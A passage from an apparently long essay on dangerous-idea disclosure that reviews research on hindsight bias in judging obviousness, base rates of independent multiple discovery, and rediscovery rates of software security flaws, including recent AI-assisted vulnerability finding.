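Lunney and Johnson think lawyers worry too much about hindsight, and they object to the experiment on several grounds. The two groups were asked different questions. Students without the answer judged whether *a* solution was obvious, which also required deciding whether one existed, while the others judged whether *this* solution was obvious. The students had only a short summary and no training in the field, so they may have relied on the one fact they could understand, that somebody had solved the problem. And a difference between the groups is a bias only if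 the informed answers are further from the truth. Nobody knows the correct answer for a marked baseball, and the judges in both real cases disagreed about whether the invention was obvious.

They then ran their own version, with a problem about designing a cheap toothbrush that cleans as well as floss and an ultrasonic brush. Two of their groups saw four possible designs and knew that only one had reached development, but not which. One of these groups wrote down its own ideas first.

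| What the students had before answering | Share calling the solution obvious |
|---|---|
| The problem and earlier products | 48% |
| The same, plus the real solution | 70% |
| The same, plus four designs, one of them real | 38% |
| Four designs, after writing down their own ideas | 58% |

The rise from 48% to 70% repeats Mandel's finding on a smaller scale. Lunney and Johnson rely most on the last row. They argue that people who have tried the problem think more like skilled people, and that this group's answer, 58%, is statistically indistinguishable from 70%. On this view, hindsight corrects outsiders' tendency to overestimate how hard a technical problem is.

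The evidence for that is thin. With about 50 people per group, a survey would usually miss a real 12-point difference. The 58% is also not significantly different from the 48% among students who had no hindsight, so the same reasoning would support the opposite conclusion. The answers were also unstable. The share of students who called the fourth design "obvious", though nobody had developed it, rose from 6% to 48% when students first wrote down their own ideas.

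The objection about truth is a good one for patents but weaker against the general finding. In the picture experiment, the wording stayed the same, the true share was known to be 20%, and the informed students' estimates were much further from it than those of the uninformed students. How soon others would reach a dangerous idea also has a true answer, though it may take years to find out.

Lunney and Johnson's point about skill still matters for disclosure. A policy adviser who hears about a dangerous idea from an unfamiliar field may overestimate how hard it would be for specialists to reach. Learning how the solution works could then improve the adviser's estimate. A specialist judging what untrained people would think of may instead underestimate how hard the idea would be for them to reach.

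In the 2022 study *The Road Not Taken*, Tan argues that once one approach to an invention has worked, it becomes hard to appreciate the good reasons there often were to try others. Uncertainty is greatest when inventors move into technology they know less well, so if Tan is right, people are most likely to underestimate the novelty of ideas that come from crossing into an unfamiliar field. The evidence comes from accepted and rejected patent applications, including cases in which an examiner rejected an invention as obvious and withdrew the rejection after the applicant objected. Withdrawals are an imperfect sign of bias, since the applicant may simply have been persuasive.

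### Which tasks give large effects

The bias can also be small. In a 2007 experiment by Birch and Bloom, adults read about a girl called Vicki who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin to another container, then rearranges all the containers. Participants who knew that the violin was now in the red container put the chance that Vicki would look there first at 34%, compared with 23% for those who did not know where it was (*d* = 0.47).

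In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) repeated the experiment seven times with about 3,000 people in all. Their combined estimate was *d* = 0.20, less than half the original. They calculate that the 2007 study, with about 50 people in each condition, had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. They doubt that an effect this small matters much when people take each other's perspective in real life.

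The experiments by Loewenstein and colleagues give larger figures on the same scale, roughly 0.43 for the puzzle and 0.96 for the pictures. A likely reason is that participants in the violin story learn exactly what Vicki saw and only have to keep track of it. With a puzzle or a hidden difference, participants have to imagine how hard the search is for someone who doesn't know where to look, which is difficult once they know the answer. Estimating how obvious an idea is is much more like the puzzle and picture tasks.

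*Outcome Knowledge and False Belief*, a review by Ghrear, Birch and Bernstein (2016), describes a similar experiment in which a blurred picture of a common object slowly became clear on a screen. Children and adults who had already seen the clear version overestimated how early other people their age would recognise the object.

The effect also depends on the kind of knowledge. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that learning the answer to a trivia question often improves people's predictions of whether others will know it, because a surprising answer is a sign that few people do. Learning the solution to an insight problem makes their predictions worse, because the solution tends to seem obvious as soon as they see it. The researchers therefore caution against applying their results to every kind of task.

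This suggests that the bias is stronger for some dangerous ideas than for others. A data hazard, such as an unexpected measurement, resembles trivia, and a finder's surprise at it is a useful clue that others don't know it. An idea hazard more often resembles an insight problem, because it may be a connection between two familiar facts that seems obvious soon after someone makes it. So a finder's sense that an idea is obvious is probably least reliable for ideas that are dangerous even without details. No experiment described here used dangerous ideas, so this is an extrapolation from puzzles.

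People who lack an idea do not seem to make an equal and opposite mistake. In an experiment described by Ghrear and colleagues, children aged three to five judged whether a puppet knew what was inside some toys. Children who knew the contents overestimated the puppet's knowledge, but those who did not know showed no matching tendency to overestimate its ignorance. If adults are similar, an uninformed person's estimate is probably less biased in this respect than the finder's.

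### What reduces the bias

Ghrear and colleagues report that the curse of knowledge persists after explicit warnings and when people can earn money by avoiding it, which agrees with the results of Mandel and of Camerer and colleagues. Asking people to think about what the other person knows may not help much either. In one line of research, participants read that a man had hated his dance class, and then heard him leave a friend a voicemail saying he could think of no better way to spend his Tuesday evenings. They tended to assume that the friend would hear the sarcasm. *Lifting the curse of knowing* (Damen, van Amelsvoort and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which participants first had to state what the friend knew and were corrected if they got it wrong. They still expected the friend to hear the sarcasm.

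Damen and colleagues then tried two kinds of feedback on 142 students, each of whom read 12 such stories. Some learned whether their judgment was correct. Others read how the friend had actually understood the message, but weren't explicitly told whether their own answer was right. The researchers expected the first kind to work better. Both kinds led students to revise their judgment of the current story, but only reading how the friend had understood the message reduced the bias.

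Telling people how hard a task is can also help. In the third experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues, 59 students repeatedly chose between guesses of how many viewers would find the difference between two pictures. Some guesses came from people who already knew the difference, and others from people who did not. From the third round on, the students also learned how many viewers had actually found it. The share who paid ten cents extra for the informed guesses fell from 34% in the fourth round to 19% in the sixth.

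A finder rarely gets feedback like this. Rediscovery may take years, and publishing an idea makes it impossible to learn when others would have found it. Hindsight also weakens the feedback that does arrive. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a look back at Fischhoff's paper, describes how people who underestimate how much an event has taught them can come to see the past as unsurprising, which leaves them badly unprepared for surprises in the future. Someone who has forgotten how unexpected past discoveries were will be poor at judging how long the next one might take. Practice on harmless ideas with known histories could supply some of the missing feedback, and the results of Damen and colleagues suggest including accounts of what people without the idea tried.

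A different approach is to make the estimate before seeing the solution. According to a research summary on the 271 Patent Blog (2006), education, incentives and various jury instructions all failed to reduce hindsight bias in patent cases, and the only thing that substantially helped was to consider the earlier inventions and the problem to be solved before looking at the invention. The summary compares this to the European approach to patents. *Patently Non-Obvious II* (Mandel, 2007) recommended splitting the US patent office's decision on obviousness into two parts.

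A disclosure review usually starts with the finder explaining the idea. The reviewers then discuss how obvious it is, but by then hindsight can affect their judgment too. It would be better to give at least one reviewer only the problem and the public background, and to record what that person suggests and how long it takes. Asking reviewers for their own ideas first may not help if they still judge obviousness after seeing the finder's. In the toothbrush experiment, students who wrote down their own ideas before seeing the designs were more inclined than the comparison group to call the real design obvious.

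This is hardest to do with idea hazards. If the dangerous step is to ask a certain question, a reviewer who is given the question already has most of the idea. The finder can describe a broader problem instead, but if the reviewer then fails to reach the idea, that may be only because the description was vague.

Reviewers could also ask anyone who calls an idea obvious to give evidence. For many years, the main US patent appeals court treated a combination of known elements as obvious only if something taught, suggested or motivated combining them. Mandel's second set of experiments did not show that this requirement reduces hindsight bias in the way its supporters claim, though he thought it might help with complex technology. The Supreme Court's warning in *KSR* that obvious combinations often go unwritten applies to reviewers too.

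Lunney and Johnson favour the older check of asking why nobody else thought of the solution if it was so easy. If many capable people tried for years to solve a problem and failed, the solution probably was not obvious. Mandel found that showing participants this general kind of evidence did not remove their bias, so people may need to consider it before they see the answer. The check is also weaker for dangerous ideas, because others may have found the idea and kept quiet.

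Correcting for hindsight can go too far. From the 1940s to 1982, obviousness was the reason for about 65% of patent holders' losses in US infringement appeals. By 2005 the figure was below 5%. Lunney and Johnson think judges' fear of hindsight was one cause of the drop, and that courts ended up protecting trivial inventions. Disclosure reviewers who dismissed every claim of obviousness as hindsight would similarly end up withholding common knowledge.

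### Do language models escape it?

IPWatchdog's *Hindsight Bias in Patent Examination* (2023), an opinion article, recommends AI for patent examination because, it argues, AI models aren't subject to emotions or biases as human examiners are. This argument is weak because Fischhoff attributes hindsight bias to new information changing how a person interprets everything else, not to emotion. A language model's answer also depends on all the text it has received, so a model that reads a description of a dangerous idea and then rates how obvious it was is in the same position as the students who had seen the marked baseball.

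Models also learn from text that people wrote with hindsight. Textbooks present discoveries as a sequence of sensible steps and mostly leave out the approaches that failed. A model has read far more specialist literature than any one person, so it would have to set aside a great deal to estimate what a novice would think of. This is a reason to measure whether models overestimate what people know, but it doesn't prove that they do.

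The experiments on people are easy to adapt to models. A researcher can give one copy of a model a puzzle and another copy the puzzle with its solution, ask each what share of people would solve it in ten minutes, and compare both answers with the real share. If the copy with the solution gives systematically higher figures that are further from the truth, the model has a curse of knowledge in the same sense as the students. The researcher should vary the kind of puzzle and the people whose performance the model predicts, since the effect in humans depends on the task.

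Models do have one practical advantage over people, who cannot choose to forget an idea once they have heard it. A fresh copy of a model can work from the problem alone while another copy judges the finished idea. This gives a real foresight judgment only if the idea was not in the model's training data. Old discoveries usually are in the training data, so the model may recall the solution while appearing to work it out.

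### Which way the error runs

The typical finder of a dangerous idea is a specialist who has just had an insight. These biases make the idea seem better known and easier to think of than it is, so the finder expects others to have it soon, sees little point in keeping it secret, and discloses it too readily.

The earlier model of disclosure illustrates when this matters. Suppose a defence would remove 60% of the danger, so publishing is right in that model only if the chance that attackers already have the idea is above 40%. Suppose also that an unbiased estimate of that chance is 30%. If the finder mixes that estimate with personal knowledge of the idea as in the formula of Camerer and colleagues, with an invented *w* of 0.25, the finder arrives at 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 30% = 47.5% and publishes. With a lead time of ten years, the mistake adds the equivalent of (1 − 0.3 − 0.6) × 10 = 1 year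 of full danger.

If the unbiased estimate were 5%, the same bias would raise it only to about 29%, and the finder would still correctly stay silent. The bias changes decisions mainly in fairly close cases. Subtracting a fixed amount is not a reliable correction, because the effects in these experiments range from slight to very large, and nobody has measured *w* for dangerous ideas. An estimate from someone who has not heard the idea is a better guide, where it is safe to get one.

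The error may be worst when specialists judge what untrained people would think of, because they have to set aside years of learning. The headset experts did this badly even for a simple device. When specialists judge what other specialists would think of, they all have roughly the same knowledge, and many of the others may indeed find the idea obvious.

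## How often do several scientists reach the same discovery independently?

Scientists often make the same discovery without knowing of each other's work. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. The history of such cases offers a base rate for how often someone else reaches the same idea, though the rate depends heavily on which discoveries one counts. Someone who has just had a dangerous idea probably finds it more obvious than it is, and can use this base rate as a check.

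### Lists of famous cases

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any one inventor.

Robert Merton, another sociologist, studied 264 cases in 1961. He argued that every discovery is potentially a multiple discovery, so only the discoveries made once need a special explanation. Part of his evidence was that a discovery can look unique only because nobody knows that someone else made it too. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives his example of the chemist Henry Cavendish, who left many findings unpublished. Other scientists later made the same discoveries without knowing of his.

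In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012), the legal scholar Mark Lemley reviewed the best-known inventions and concluded that two or more teams had reached almost all of them independently at nearly the same time.

None of these lists shows how often independent discovery happens. The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that they show only that it is possible, because nobody compiled a matching list of discoveries made once. The lists also consist mostly of famous discoveries, which many people may have been pursuing. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) conceded that historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many others tried and failed. He therefore could not say how many competent scientists must work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. Someone who finds a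 dangerous idea needs to know this to estimate how long it will take others to find it.

### The chance model

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested in 1963 that chance alone might produce the pattern in Merton's list. He imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach up and grab one at random. Some apples would have several men holding them, and many would have none.

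If each possible discovery has *m* independent finders on average, the Poisson distribution gives the chance that exactly *k* people find it:

P(*k*) = *m*ᵏe⁻ᵐ/*k*!

With *m* = 1, nobody finds 37% of possible discoveries, one person finds another 37%, and two or more people find the remaining 26%. Somebody therefore finds 63% of possible discoveries, and multiples account for about 42% of those.

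If one person has made a discovery, the probability in this model that at least one other person also makes it is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. The searchers are independent, so one person's success does not change anyone else's chances. The 63% is higher than the 42% of discoveries that are multiples because each multiple has at least two finders, so multiples account for a larger share of finders than of discoveries.

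The predictions come close to Merton's counts for discoveries with two to four finders:

| Independent finders | Predicted per 1,000 possible discoveries | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | unknown |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 0.6 | 11 |

In *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of summaries of his own papers, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton reports that the Poisson model accounts for almost all the variation in both Merton's counts and those of Ogburn and Thomas. In 1979 he tested three explanations on 579 cases of independent discovery and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance had the most support, followed by the spirit of the times, then individual genius. He also concluded that if chance plays this large a part, many possible discoveries are never made, so scientific progress is far from inevitable.

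The model's weak point is its mean, *m*, which researchers have to infer from multiples alone because the data omit the two largest groups, discoveries with one finder and with none. In a Poisson distribution the ratio of triplets to doublets is *m*/3, so Merton's 51 triplets and 179 doublets imply a mean of about 0.85. But Simonton thinks the lists may badly undercount multiples, especially those with few finders. If historians missed half the doublets and none of the triplets, the mean falls to 0.43. The share of possible discoveries that nobody makes then rises from 43% to 65%, and the share of actual discoveries that are multiples falls from 37% to 20%.

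The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected in 1983 that discoverers are not independent. News of a discovery spreads and other people stop looking for it, so each success lowers the chance of another. They preferred a model that includes this effect. The choice of model matters because quite different processes can produce the same pattern of discoveries made two or three times. In computer simulations, versions of the chance model with and without communication produced the same pattern but different numbers of discoveries that nobody makes.

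Another problem appears in the last row of the table, where the model predicts fewer than one discovery with six or more finders but Merton found eleven. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same long tail of discoveries with many finders in a later list of 1,434 cases by Simonton and in two modern data sets. A likely reason is that *m* differs from one discovery to another. A few problems attract many scientists while most attract hardly any, so an average over all of them may describe neither kind well.

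### Surveys and archives

Counting how many ordinary research projects have a rival is a better way to get a rate. The sociologist Warren Hagstrom did this in a 1966 survey of 1,947 American mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. He asked whether another scientist had ever published their discovery before they did. Of those who answered, 63% said it had happened at least once and 16% said more than once. About a third were concerned that it would happen to their current work, according to the abstract of his paper, *Competition in Science* (1974).

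The risk of being scooped on any one project is much lower than the risk over a career. Hagstrom also found that 1.2% of respondents had already been scooped on their current project. Clancy assumes that the average respondent was halfway through, which gives a risk of about 2.5% per project. This is consistent with the career figure, since a scientist with 40 independent projects, each with a 2.5% risk, has a 64% chance of being scooped at least once.

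Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein reached a similar figure without relying on memory. They studied structural biology, in which researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Teams normally deposit a finished model in the Protein Data Bank before publication, and it usually stays confidential until the paper appears. Hill and Stein could therefore identify cases where two teams had finished work on closely related proteins without seeing each other's results. Between 1999 and 2017 this happened for 2.9% of proteins.

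Michaël Bikard looked for "idea twins" in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. He reasoned that if later authors repeatedly cite the same two papers side by side in one set of brackets, they probably regard both as sources of the same idea. His algorithm found 10,927 such pairs with similar wording and close publication dates. The papers in these pairs make up less than 0.1% of the 29.3 million in the database. Clancy explains that this percentage understates how often scientists make the same discovery, because the algorithm can detect a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and the full text of at least three papers citing both is available.

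In evolutionary medicine, Painter and colleagues tracked technical words that were new to the field and stayed in use. Of 3,488 such words, 197 (5.6%) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers had the same author, so the share that involved independent discovery is lower.

If 3% of discoveries are multiples, the Poisson model gives a mean of about 0.06 scientists independently making each potential discovery, compared with the mean of 1 that fits Merton's list. The chance that someone else also makes a given scientist's discovery is then about 6%, compared with 63% when the mean is 1.

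### What counts as the same discovery

Some of these differences come from how "the same discovery" is defined. Thomas Edison, Joseph Swan and Alexander Lodygin all have claims to the light bulb, but their lamps differed in design. Their work is a multiple discovery only if a historian counts the electric light bulb as one invention rather than counting each design separately.

The US patent office used to apply a strict definition of what counts as the same invention. Until 2013 it awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, so if two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, it held a proceeding to decide who had been first. Between 1998 and 2014, 1,329 of these proceedings ended in a decision. Clancy compares them with 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period, which gives a rate of about 0.02%.

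Li and colleagues use a much looser definition, based on citations. If later authors cite a paper but no longer cite the older work it relied on, the paper has probably replaced that work. When several influential papers replace the same older paper, Li and colleagues count them as a multiple discovery. In their subtitle, they describe breakthroughs as "multiple, not singular". As evidence, they show that these papers share a field with the work they replaced 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% by chance. But two papers in one field can replace the same older paper with quite different ideas.

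Independence is also hard to establish from citations. Li and colleagues treat two 1953 DNA papers, one by Watson and Crick and the other by Franklin and Gosling, as independent proposals of the double helix, but Watson and Crick had drawn on Franklin's unpublished data.

Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, identify a further problem with the citation measure that Li and colleagues use. If one of two twin papers cites the other, that citation alone can move the citing paper's score from the highest possible value to the lowest, which hides the cases researchers want to find. Kim and colleagues instead use a machine-learning model of the whole citation network to look for papers that influenced later work in nearly the same way. The ten papers that the two measures scored most differently were all connected with simultaneous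 discoveries. But Kim and colleagues also count a single breakthrough that the same authors spread over several papers as a simultaneous discovery, so not every case is evidence of independent work.

A finder also has to choose how broadly to define the same idea. Someone else is more likely to think of the general approach than to work out the finder's specific version, and for an idea hazard the general approach may be the dangerous part. The low rates for patents and proteins come from fairly specific matches, so they may understate how often people arrive at a general idea.

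### Gaps in time and missed earlier work

In most of the cases listed by Ogburn and Thomas, the independent discoveries came within the same decade, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*. Modern simultaneous discoveries are often even closer together, and many of Bikard's pairs of papers appeared back to back in one issue of a journal. An idea that nobody else finds quickly might still have been found independently later. Once a discovery is well known, the people able to repeat it hear about it and work on something else, so rediscoveries that would have taken 15 years rarely happen.

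When the first publication goes unnoticed, rediscovery can come decades later. *Re-inventing Willis* traces several mathematical models that researchers found repeatedly. Bienaymé and Cournot described the branching process, a model of how family lines grow or die out, in the 1840s. Galton and Watson found it again in the 1870s, and at least five more groups did so in the twentieth century. The paper includes only cases in which the later researchers used the same mathematical approach.

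Researchers also overlook work that is easy to find. In 2011, Karen Robinson and Steven Goodman examined 1,523 clinical trials, using published reviews to identify earlier trials of the same question. The median trial cited 21% of the earlier trials. Among the 1,101 trials with at least five earlier trials to cite, 46% cited one or none. Some researchers surely knew of trials they did not cite, so the uncited share is an upper limit on the share they were unaware of, though a very high one for a field in which needless repetition can harm patients.

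Examiners rejected 56% of a sample of 1.4 million US patent applications at some point for lack of novelty, even though applicants have a strong financial reason to search earlier work. Many applicants deliberately claim too much and expect to narrow the claim later. Secrecy explains only a little of the overlap. US applications could once stay secret for years, but when the patent office began publishing them after 18 months, applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by only 5–15%.

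A finder's impression that an idea has never appeared in print deserves little weight without a careful search. The search should cover neighbouring fields and older terms, since the branching process appeared in work on family names, genetics, telephone traffic and nuclear physics.

### From the record to a base rate

Clancy turns the scooping figures into a rough estimate of lead time. Suppose a one-year project has a 2–3% chance of being scooped during that year. If its author abandons it and the risk stays the same each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody else will have published the idea after 20 years. If the same 2–3% risk is spread over a two-year project, the chance is 74–82%.

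Clancy also estimates the rate from patents. Examiners cited about 14% of patents from 1999–2007 when rejecting a later application for lack of novelty. At most about 57% of such rejections seem serious enough to stop an application altogether, so perhaps 8% of patents are reinvented within a decade, or 0.8% a year. He puts little weight on this figure because some of those applicants were copying and others gave up after finding the earlier patent.

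The next table applies such rates to different periods. The 10% is Clancy's illustrative figure for an important paper, not a measurement.

| Chance per year that someone else finds it | Within 3 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (rough estimate from patents) | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 2.5% (typical paper) | 7% | 22% | 40% |
| 10% (important paper) | 27% | 65% | 88% |

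The 2.5% may be only about half the true rate, because scientists count themselves as scooped only when the rival finishes first. A rival who would have finished second also matters to someone thinking of staying silent. Secret discoveries are also missing, such as the British government's early work on public-key cryptography. All these figures describe researchers working in the open, so they don't show how soon an untrained person would reach the same idea.

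The number of people looking for a discovery probably matters more than any of these corrections. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only what scientists could know before starting work. Far more teams pursued the promising structures, and the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins whose structures several teams found independently averaged 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Clancy concludes that discoveries are least likely to be repeated when their importance is clear only afterwards, since few people had a reason to look for them. Other people may therefore soon find a dangerous idea that solves a famous problem, but they could take decades to find one that comes from an odd question in a field with little activity.

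Scientists are also less likely to make the same discoveries when they are cut off from each other's current work. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations that went to the other side fell by 85%. The titles of papers from the two sides grew less alike every year until the war ended, as scientists who no longer read each other's work moved towards different questions.

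The Cold War kept mathematicians apart for longer. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in the United States who might know how to solve it. He got help from a Soviet colleague, whose countrymen had worked extensively on such problems. Yet when the Soviet Union collapsed and its mathematics became widely available, the total number of papers and their citations did not change much. Perhaps the most important results had already reached the other side, or mathematicians on both sides had found them independently.

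The length of time an idea has been within reach also helps a finder estimate how soon someone else will find it. Suppose half of all ideas have a 10% chance of being found each year and half have a 1% chance, and nobody can tell which are which. A new idea then has a 5.5% chance of being found in its first year. If nobody has found it after 20 years within reach, it is probably in the 1% group, and its chance of being found in the next year is only about 2.2%. This estimate works only if earlier finders would have disclosed the idea, which is doubtful if it looks dangerous. It is also of little use for an idea that depends on a technique invented last year, because hardly anyone has had time to look.

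## How often is a security flaw found twice, and is AI raising the rate?

Most discoveries in the historical record were harmless, and historians disagree about which of them count as the same one. Software security flaws avoid both problems. A flaw that lets an outsider take over a computer is plainly dangerous, and engineers can check whether two reports describe the same flaw because each flaw has a specific location in a program's code. Software makers record when reports arrive, and many pay for them, which gives a second person who finds a flaw a reason to report it too. Researchers can therefore measure the rediscovery rate, the share of flaws that someone else finds independently within a stated time. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, uses the chance of rediscovery to measure how hard a flaw is to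 find.

Even these records miss some repeat discoveries. The Heartbleed flaw went unnoticed for about three years in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, until a Google researcher and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it within days of each other in 2014. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) point out in *Taking Stock* that OpenSSL's own list of flaws names only the Google researcher.

### Why governments care about the rate

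Intelligence agencies and police forces use zero-days, flaws that the software's maker has not yet fixed, to get into their targets' computers. In the United States, several agencies decide together, through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whether to keep such a flaw secret or report it so it can be fixed. If they keep it secret, they can go on using it, but everyone who runs the software stays exposed to anyone else who finds it.

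The dispute over whether government agencies should keep security flaws secret is largely about how often someone else finds the same flaws. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argues that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose a flaw held by the National Security Agency (NSA). Herr told CyberScoop that a high rediscovery rate means agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine each decision more strictly. For years neither side had much data. Matt Tait, a former specialist at the British agency GCHQ, says in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that the debate often relied on "base assertions and anecdotes".

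### What a private stockpile showed

In the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) used the records of a private group that looks for security flaws and writes exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. They checked which of the underlying flaws outsiders had since found and made public. The share was about 40% over the whole 14 years, 5.76% for one-year periods and 0.87% for 90-day periods.

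The report's best-known result, the 5.76%, is easy to misread. Ablon and Bogart divided the 14 years into one-year windows, calculated the share of the stockpile that outsiders had exposed in each, and took the median. The shares varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points, and the median doesn't show how high they were in the worst years. For 30-day windows the median was zero, even though outsiders eventually found two in five of the flaws.

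A second analysis in the same report suggests a higher risk. For the 127 exploits with good enough dates, Ablon and Bogart estimated how long each flaw stayed unknown to the public. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, half within about five years, and the average life was 6.9 years. If the risk is constant, as their model assumes, that average implies a chance of 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or about 13%, that outsiders expose a given flaw in its first year. Leaving out exploits without good dates may explain part of the gap between 13% and 5.7%. Still, an agency that used 5.7% as the yearly risk for each flaw it holds could underestimate that risk by a factor of two.

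Ablon and Bogart also looked for signs that a flaw would stay secret for a long time. They compared types of flaw, types of exploit, operating systems, and open and closed source code, and found no statistically significant differences, though they had so few exposed flaws that they could have missed real differences. A former manager of exploit developers told them that the best sign of a long life was that other researchers had already searched thoroughly for flaws of the same class. Estimating an idea's lead time from how long it has been within reach relies on the same reasoning.

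### What software makers' records showed

Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports in the records of four software projects. They included only flaws of high or critical severity, except in OpenSSL, where they also included medium ones. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two parties had reported it.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Flaws with a second finder | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
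| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures come from an October 2017 revision. The first version, from July, gave higher ones, which Naked Security reported as 15% to 20% within a year. Herr and colleagues then found that some of the Chrome duplicates were flaws reported twice by the same person or by Google's automatic testing system. They also dropped a calculation about the NSA. In July they had suggested that rediscovery of flaws the government kept secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. In the revision, they acknowledge that outsiders know too little about the government's stock of secret flaws to apply the rediscovery rates to it.

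Second finders usually came quickly. Within a month of the first report, somebody else had reported 6.9% of the Chrome flaws and 13.9% of the Android flaws. By three months the shares were 9.5% and 20.2%, and they rose little after that. They levelled off partly because a second finder gains little by reporting a flaw once the software's maker has published a fix, so later finds mostly go unrecorded. Open-source projects can publish a fix within a week, which may help explain OpenSSL's low figure. The 12.7% is therefore closer to the share of flaws that two parties find before a fix than to the risk that a flaw kept secret and unfixed for a year would be found again. That risk would be higher if people kept searching at the same pace.

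Other errors raise the measured rate. A researcher's published work can show others where to look, so some second finds are not independent. People also sometimes report one flaw under several names to collect more than one payment.

Some flaws are much easier to find than others. About 20% of the rediscovered Chrome flaws had three or more finders. If all the flaws were equally easy to find, the Poisson model would predict about 7%. The most dangerous flaws may be among the harder ones. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1% in the next category down. So an average rate will be too high for some flaws and too low for others, even within one program.

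### Why the two studies disagree

Herr and colleagues thought the RAND figures too low, particularly the one for 90 days. Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things.

The private group picked flaws that it could turn into working exploits, and about 60% of them affected closed-source software, mostly Microsoft's. Herr and colleagues studied open-source software and included serious flaws that may never have been exploitable. The stockpiled flaws also went unreported for years, while the reported ones were usually fixed within weeks.

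The studies also differ on who counts as a finder. The RAND study counted a rediscovery only when an outsider found and published a flaw that the private group already held, so it could not detect cases where a criminal gang or foreign agency found the same flaw and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues counted a flaw found by any two parties, including Google's own testing system and an outside researcher.

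Neither study measures how often two rival governments find the same flaw, which is what officials most need to know when deciding whether to keep a flaw secret. Ablon and Bogart think this figure could be higher than theirs, because government teams may look for similar things with similar methods. It could also be lower, because a team that already has a few ways into a program has little reason to search for more. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA tools, which let outsiders see part of a real stockpile. Others had already found one of the five serious flaws in the leak (20%), but five flaws are far too few to give a rate.

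Google recorded 287 serious Android flaws in 2016. At the estimated rate of 6%, someone else would have found about 17 of them, compared with about 63 at the estimated rate of 21.9%.

A low rate would not settle the policy dispute, though. Ablon and Bogart explain that two searchers may seldom find the same flaw either because flaws are hard to find or because there are so many of them. If flaws are plentiful, fixing one protects users only a little, since an attacker can use another. But some people argue that even a small chance of an enemy finding the same flaw is unacceptable when millions of people run the software.

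### When many people run the same models

Language models have made it much easier to search for flaws. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, argues that this has removed most of the reason for secrecy. He thinks models are now as good as almost any security researcher, so attackers can get the same results from their own models without waiting for anyone to publish. In his view, the scarce skill is now telling real flaws from false alarms.

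The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, have received duplicate reports of security flaws. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides by curl's lead developer, describes how the project first received a flood of worthless AI-written reports and stopped its bounty programme in February 2026. The project then began to receive many good reports. Stenberg attributes the duplicates among them to several people running the same tools.

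By contrast, tests that compare different AI tools suggest that they rarely find the same flaws. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Echo gave three models the same code from three widely used open-source projects, with the same instructions and checks. The models were Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. After Echo removed repeats and false alarms, 121 distinct potential issues remained. Of these, one was found by all three models, 20 were found by two, and 100 were found by only one. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) reports similarly low agreement among AI security tools.

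When one of the three models in Echo's comparison found an issue, at least one of the other two also found it 30% of the time (43 of 143 finds, counting an issue once for each model that found it). That is a lot of overlap for one search per model, especially as the searches cost from about $22 to about $303 each. More searches would probably increase it. Echo's business is fixing vulnerable software, so it has an interest in concluding that one model is not enough, but it reported the counts behind this calculation.

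Stenberg's experience and Echo's experiment are compatible, because two people who run the same model on the same code are likely to get many of the same results, while results from different models will overlap less. So AI raises the rediscovery rate most when finders and attackers use the same few models. GLM-5.3 is open-weight, so anyone can download it, and its maker cannot monitor whether people use it to attack software.

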